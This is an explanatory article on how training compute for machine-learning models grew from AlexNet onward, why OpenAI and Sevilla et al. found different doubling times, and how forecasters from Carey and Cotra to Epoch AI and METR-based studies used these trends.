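*One weird trick for parallelizing convolutional neural networks* (Krizhevsky, 2014) used data parallelism for convolutional layers and model parallelism for fully connected layers. Convolutional layers do 90–95% of the computation but contain only about 5% of the weights, so data parallelism lets GPUs share most of the work while exchanging little data. Fully connected layers contain most of the weights but do little of the computation, which makes model parallelism a better fit. Eight GPUs cut the training time of a network much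 like AlexNet from 98 hours to 15.7, a 6.25-fold speed-up, though the share of photographs for which its top guess was wrong rose from 42.3% to 43.3%. Using smaller batches in the fully connected layers recovered almost half of the lost accuracy.

Better software also helped training runs grow. Krizhevsky's program took 98 hours to make 90 passes through the training data on one K20 GPU, while he reports that Facebook's took 227 hours on a GeForce Titan.

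VGG suited data parallelism much better than AlexNet. It had a little over twice as many weights to exchange but did about 21 times as much computation per image, so the GPUs spent a smaller share of their time communicating. Simonyan and Zisserman got a 3.75-fold speed-up from four GPUs with plain data parallelism.

Baidu's first *Deep Speech* (2014) typically split its batches across two or four GPUs. For *Deep Speech 2*, the team wrote its own program to add up the corrections from all the GPUs. The program was about 15 times as fast as the standard one on 16 GPUs and made whole training runs 2.5 times as fast. Time per pass then roughly halved with each doubling of the number of GPUs, and the team timed the adding-up step on up to 128. But it normally trained on only 8 or 16, with 512 or 1,024 examples in a batch, because larger batches gave worse results, which had become the main limit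 on adding GPUs.

OpenAI also concluded that larger runs had limited value between 2014 and 2016 because data parallelism had diminishing returns. It says large-scale results from those years used 10 to 100 GPUs, but most of the GPU-trained models in the table above used fewer than ten.

### The move into companies

Companies hired many of the leading researchers. Google bought DNNresearch, a start-up founded by AlexNet's three creators, in March 2013, and DeepMind in January 2014. Facebook opened an AI lab under Yann LeCun, a pioneer of convolutional networks, in December 2013, and Baidu hired Andrew Ng to lead its research in May 2014. That September, Nvidia released cuDNN, a free library of fast neural-network routines for its GPUs, which saved research groups from writing their own.

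Several of the researchers moved to companies. Krizhevsky wrote his 2014 paper at Google. Three of the six people behind Stanford's GPU version of the cat network, including Ng, later worked on Deep Speech 2, and both of VGG's creators joined DeepMind. Five of the seven models in the table after AlexNet came from companies, including both from 2015. The list is short and hand-picked, but it shows a clear shift toward companies.

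However, company money does not explain the growth in final training runs very well. Two university researchers trained VGG on four graphics cards donated by Nvidia. Each of their networks took 56 to 84 GPU-days, about as much as the highest estimate for Baidu's Deep Speech 2. Baidu's run used more compute mainly because its chips were somewhat faster and its software kept them busier. A well-funded university group could have afforded the 16 cards Baidu used.

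Companies probably mattered more for the work surrounding the final training run than for the run itself. Deep Speech 2 had 34 authors, some of whom wrote custom software for communication and memory. Baidu's own recordings made up 8,600 of the 11,940 hours of English speech. The team wanted shorter training times mainly to test more designs, and the compute estimates exclude those trial runs.

Hernandez and Brown point out that spending and parallelism go together, because researchers need both the money to get more GPUs and a method that can use them. Until 2015, finding such a method was often harder than finding the money. Companies began spending far more on individual runs only afterwards, starting with AlphaGo.

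## Why did OpenAI find a faster doubling, and how did forecasters use the estimates?

Before the 2022 paper, the usual figure for growth in training compute came from OpenAI. In May 2018, Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez estimated that the compute used in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012. (They first gave 3.5 months, which appears in some early forecasts.) Compute that doubles every 3.4 months grows more than 11x a year, compared with 4.3x a year at the 5.7-month doubling time that Sevilla and his co-authors found. Over ten years, the faster rate multiplies compute by about 4 × 10^10 and the slower one by about 2 × 10^6, so forecasts a decade ahead could differ 20,000-fold depending on the rate chosen.

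### From AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero

Amodei and Hernandez used 15 systems that were well known, took a lot of compute for their time and came with enough detail to estimate that compute. The last system in their data to set a compute record was AlphaGo Zero, a version of DeepMind's Go program that learned only by playing against itself. It appeared in October 2017 and took about 300,000 times as much compute as AlexNet. That is about 18 doublings in 61 months, so these two models alone give a doubling time of 3.4 months.

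Only about a third of those doublings came before 2016. By December 2015, Deep Speech 2 had used at most 55 times as much compute as AlexNet. The remaining growth, more than 5,000-fold, took 22 months, so compute doubled in less than two months on average. OpenAI's rate therefore describes the years up to 2015 poorly.

OpenAI attributes the later surge to methods that let many more chips work at once. Researchers learned to train with much larger batches and began using Google's TPUs, chips designed for neural networks. In architecture search, a program looks for good network designs by training many candidates, 12,800 in one example. The search is easy to spread over many machines because each candidate can train separately. Self-play, in which a program generates its own training games, is also easy to spread over many machines.

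### The same years with more models

Sevilla and colleagues tested whether their larger dataset would reproduce OpenAI's result over the same period, from AlexNet to AlphaZero, a successor to AlphaGo Zero that also played chess. These are the doubling times in months, with 95% intervals:

| Period | All models | Regular-scale | Large-scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sep 2012–Dec 2017 | 3.7 (2.8–6.2) | 4.5 (3.2–7.8) | 3.0 (2.1–3.5) |
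| Dec 2017–Feb 2022 | 4.5 (3.3–7.1) | 4.2 (3.1–6.0) | 8.7 (5.4–14.6) |
| Sep 2012–Feb 2022 | 5.7 (4.9–6.8) | 5.7 (5.0–6.8) | 10.7 (7.8–27.2) |

The large-scale models begin in September 2015. Using 31 models instead of OpenAI's 15 gives a doubling time of 3.7 months for the period OpenAI studied, so the small sample was not the main problem.

"Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning" offers two explanations for the gap between OpenAI's doubling time of 3.4 months and its own estimate of 5.7 months. A single trend may have slowed after 2017. Or a separate group of very large models may have split off in late 2015, in which case OpenAI mixed two trends. According to the paper, either the longer period it covers or the separation of the large models is enough to explain the difference.

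Their table supports only half of that explanation. Extending the period to 2022 raises the doubling time from 3.7 to 5.7 months with the large models still included. Removing the large models but keeping OpenAI's period raises it only to 4.5 months. The intervals are also wide enough that the data up to 2017 are compatible with both 3.4 and 5.7 months.

Compute for all models grew faster within each of the two shorter periods than over the whole decade, which is possible because the fitted line drops between the periods. The line for the earlier period reaches about 10^21 FLOP at the end of 2017, but the line for the later period starts at about 5 × 10^19 FLOP. Regular-scale models show a smaller drop, about fivefold, so the AlphaGo systems can't be the only cause. The later period has twice as many models as the earlier one, and a change in the kinds of model in the dataset may explain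 part of the drop.

### Were the large models a separate group?

As with the low outliers, Sevilla and colleagues picked the large-scale models by eye, starting with AlphaGo, and then chose a threshold that matched their picks. A model counted as large-scale if the logarithm of its training compute was at least 0.76 standard deviations above the average for models from around the same time.

This threshold is low enough that about 22% of values in a bell-shaped distribution would exceed it. Of the 79 models from 2016 to 2022, 19 (24%) did. A single trend with a lot of scatter would have produced about as many, so the number of models above the threshold is not evidence that two groups exist.

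The authors favour two groups for other reasons. They think this account better predicts the stall in compute growth among the largest models after 2017. They also believe that companies began spending far more on flagship projects than earlier trends suggested, and cite rough estimates of $35 million for AlphaGo Zero and $4.6 million for GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model.

The first of those figures is probably too high. Carey (2018), in *Interpreting AI compute trends*, calculated that AlphaGo Zero's final run would have cost $35 million at the prices Google charged outside customers, but probably cost Google about $3 million. Even $3 million is far more than the roughly $110 in GPU costs for Deep Speech 2's final run, so the argument about spending is the stronger of the two.

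Still, Sevilla and colleagues say they are "not confident" in the distinction between regular-scale and large-scale models. They list 13 models that could reasonably go in either group. They put the gap between the groups at 10 to 100 times in their abstract and at 100 to 1,000 times in their conclusion. But the doubling time for regular-scale models depends little on where the threshold is set. Lowering it to 0.54 enlarges the large-scale group from 20 models to 32 but only raises the regular-scale doubling time from 6.0 to 6.7 months.

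AlphaGo Zero and AlphaGo Master, both from 2017, have an outsized effect on any trend in the largest models. They make growth look faster in OpenAI's data because they come at the end, and they make later growth look slower in data that run to 2022 because they come near the beginning of the large-scale group.

### Forecasts before the 2022 paper

The first forecasts from OpenAI's trend were mostly about how soon it would have to stop. Carey started from the 3.5-month figure, at which compute grows tenfold in just under a year. The price of computation was falling tenfold only every 4 to 12 years, so the cost of the largest experiment would rise tenfold every 1.1 to 1.4 years. (Carey's formula contains a small slip. The same inputs give 1.05 to 1.3 years, which brings the dates below forward by a few months.)

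AlphaGo Zero had cost about $10 million, including trial runs. At Carey's rate, within 3.5 to 4.5 years an experiment would cost $20 billion, about the annual research budget of Amazon or Google. Within five to six years it would cost $200 billion, or 1% of US GDP. Much cheaper specialised chips might add three or four years, so the trend could last about ten years at most.

Carey presented these dates as upper bounds, and growth slowed long before costs reached the levels they were based on. OpenAI's Greg Brockman was more optimistic. Carey quotes him telling a congressional committee that OpenAI expected the trend to continue for another five years with existing hardware technology, which would have multiplied compute by about 140,000. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, used only about 100 times as much compute as AlphaGo Zero.

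Ajeya Cotra's draft report *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020) relied much less on the recent rate of growth. TAI stands for transformative AI, meaning AI with an impact at least as large as the Industrial Revolution's. As Epoch AI explains in its summary, Cotra estimated how much training compute such a system would need by comparing it with the computation done by the human brain or over the course of evolution. The middle estimates for these comparisons ran from about 10^28 to 10^41 FLOP. Cotra then asked when a developer could afford that much, which depended on three inputs:

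- spending on the largest run, which would double every two years after 2025 until it reached 1% of GDP
- the price of computation, which would halve about every 2.5 years
- better algorithms, which would halve the compute needed every two to three years

Cotra's report came out before the 2022 paper, so it could not have used the six-month estimate. It also did not extend OpenAI's rate beyond 2025. Its assumptions about spending and prices together imply that compute would rise rapidly from 2020 to 2025, then grow about 1.9x a year. Cotra's median date for transformative AI was 2050.

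By 2021, OpenAI's trend had clearly broken. Lyzhov (2021), in *AI and Compute trend isn't predictive of what is happening*, added newer models to OpenAI's chart. Compute for the largest training run had doubled about ten times from 2015 to 2018 but less than once in the following three years. Getting back on trend would have taken a model with roughly 100 times the compute of GPT-3, costing $0.2 billion to $1.5 billion. The slowdown looks especially sharp because it is measured from AlphaGo Zero.

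In *AI and Compute*, a report for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Lohn and Musser (2022) nevertheless extrapolated the 3.4-month doubling to show that it could not last. They estimated the cost of computation from what Google charged for its TPUs. At those prices, a single training run would cost more than the search for the Higgs boson ($13 billion) in May 2023 and more than US GDP in June 2026. If the compute available per dollar doubled every two years, the cost would still pass US GDP in May 2027, only 11 months later.

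They concluded that the trend would break within two or three years at the latest, and might already have broken. Their own figures suggest that it had. They write that the 3.4-month doubling continued "more or less uninterrupted" up to GPT-3, but they also calculate that GPT-3 used less than a fifth of the compute the trend predicted. They put growth from AlexNet to the largest model of 2020 at 600,000-fold, which is a doubling every 4.8 months.

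Lohn and Musser's advice also depended on the rate they chose. They expected progress to rely more on algorithms and less on additional compute, and recommended that governments invest in researchers rather than simply try to outspend rivals on computing power. But even if 11x growth a year is unaffordable, it does not follow that 4x or 5x growth is. If compute doubled every 5.7 months from GPT-3's level, at the same prices, the cost of a training run would not reach US GDP until about 2031.

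### Forecasts from the larger dataset

In Epoch AI's 2023 report on training costs, Ben Cottier used the 2022 dataset to project when a single training run would cost $233 billion, about 1% of US GDP. Extending the average growth in costs, 0.49 orders of magnitude (OOMs) a year, gave 2032 (90% interval 2031 to 2036). Cottier's preferred forecast was 2040, with an interval from 2033 to 2062. It started from an estimated cost of $380 million in 2025 and assumed growth of 0.2 OOMs a year, partly because he expected spending to slow.

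That slower rate matches the growth in cost that Cottier found for large-scale models. He notes that the growth in cost was probably so low mainly because of early outliers such as AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero. These two systems probably made this trend too flat, even though they had made OpenAI's trend too steep for later forecasts.

Later data are closer to the simple extrapolation. Epoch AI's *How much does it cost to train frontier AI models?* estimates that the cost of the largest training runs has grown 2.4x a year since 2016, or 0.38 OOMs, and projects that they will cost more than $1 billion by 2027. Epoch AI's November 2026 dashboard gives 3.5x a year, or 0.54 OOMs. These estimates cover different models and years, but both are well above 0.2 OOMs a year.

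In its 2024 update, Epoch AI replaced the old definition of large-scale models with a simpler one for frontier models, which are those that were among the ten with the most training compute when they came out. Compute for these models grew 5.3x a year from 2010 to May 2024, compared with 4.1x for all notable models. Frontier growth slowed to about 4.2x a year after 2018 (90% interval 3.6x to 4.9x), although the date of the slowdown is uncertain. That estimate excludes AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero, and including them lowers it to 3.3x. These results look more like a single trend that slowed than two separate groups of models.

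Epoch AI tentatively explains the slowdown with a "compute overhang". In the early 2010s, researchers used far less computation than they could have bought, so they could scale up quickly once they saw that scaling worked. Training runs beyond about 10^22 FLOP needed large dedicated clusters and better hardware, which took longer to build. The tiny hardware costs of AlexNet and Deep Speech 2 fit this explanation, but they don't prove that the overhang caused the slowdown years later.

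Epoch AI also checked whether its growth rates could reproduce the size of recent models, starting from GPT-3's 3 × 10^23 FLOP in May 2020. The rows for 4x and 5x below are its results, and the other projections apply the same method:

| Growth a year | GPT-4, March 2023 (FLOP) | Gemini Ultra, December 2023 (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| 3x | 7 × 10^24 | 1.5 × 10^25 |
| 4x | 1 × 10^25 | 4 × 10^25 |
| 5x | 3 × 10^25 | 8 × 10^25 |
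| 7x | 7 × 10^25 | 3 × 10^26 |
| 11.5x (OpenAI's 3.4 months) | 3 × 10^26 | 2 × 10^27 |
| Epoch AI's estimate of actual compute | 2 × 10^25 | 5 × 10^25 |

Growth of 4x to 5x a year fits both GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra well, but the data behind those rates include the two models, so the fit is not a true test of forecasting. Epoch AI therefore repeated the exercise with only the data available before GPT-3. In those data, compute had grown 3.2x a year for notable models and 6.9x for frontier models, so a forecaster in 2020 could reasonably have chosen any rate from 3x to 7x. The resulting range includes the actual compute of both models, but its high end is 10 times its low end for GPT-4 and 20 times for Gemini Ultra. OpenAI's rate would have overestimated GPT-4's compute by a factor of about 15.

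### Recent uses of the trend

Training compute for frontier language models has grown 5x a year since 2020, or about 10,000-fold in total, according to Epoch AI's dashboard. Developers have used more chips, trained for longer and bought better hardware. Epoch AI found that training compute for language models grew faster, 9.5x a year, from 2017 to 2024, but attributes much of that to their catching up with the largest models in other fields. From mid-2020, compute for the largest language models grew about 5x a year.

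Researchers now use the compute trend to forecast what AI systems will be able to do. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) studied the "time horizon", a measure from the research organisation METR, in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*. The time horizon is how long humans take to do the software tasks that an AI agent completes with a 50% success rate. It doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025.

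Whitfill and his co-authors cite Epoch AI's 2024 estimate as evidence that training compute has grown at a steady rate. They assume that progress in algorithms also depends on compute, because researchers need it for experiments. In their model, growth in the time horizon is then proportional to growth in compute:

future horizon growth = (past horizon growth ÷ past compute growth) × future compute growth

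If compute grows half as fast, so does the time horizon. The forecasters applied this to OpenAI's spending projections, in which growth slows from about 2028. AI agents would then complete one-month tasks with 50% reliability in 2033, rather than in 2029 as the simple trend suggests. For 80% reliability, the delay is seven years.

These delays depend heavily on the assumption about algorithms. Whitfill and colleagues acknowledge that the model would no longer apply if AI systems could speed up algorithmic research without much more compute. Their experimental evidence is also limited. Within two families of language models, time horizon rose with training compute roughly as predicted but levelled off somewhat for the largest models.

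In February 2026, the blogger Scott Alexander reviewed Cotra's forecast in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, using a comparison with Epoch AI's data. Cotra had been fairly close on spending and the price of computation. The main error was expecting algorithms to become about 30% more efficient each year, when they actually became about 200% more efficient each year, a threefold gain.

Cotra had relied mainly on Hernandez and Brown's comparisons with AlexNet, and assumed somewhat slower progress to be cautious. Alexander argues that matching AlexNet had become an easy task with little room for improvement, so it was a poor guide to progress at the frontier. Replacing the old inputs with Epoch AI's figures in Tom Davidson's later version of the model moves the forecast for artificial general intelligence (AI that can match people at most intellectual work) from 2043 to 2030.

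Such a forecast depends not only on growth in compute and algorithms but also on how much compute the system would need, which is harder to check. *Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors* argues that Cotra got this part seriously wrong. Cotra had judged the algorithms of 2020 to be roughly 300 times less efficient than the brain, partly by comparing other machines with their natural counterparts, such as dialysis machines with kidneys. In *Open Thread 422*, Alexander passes on an objection from a reader, David Schneider-Joseph, that most of those comparisons would have given nearly the same answer 20 years earlier or later.
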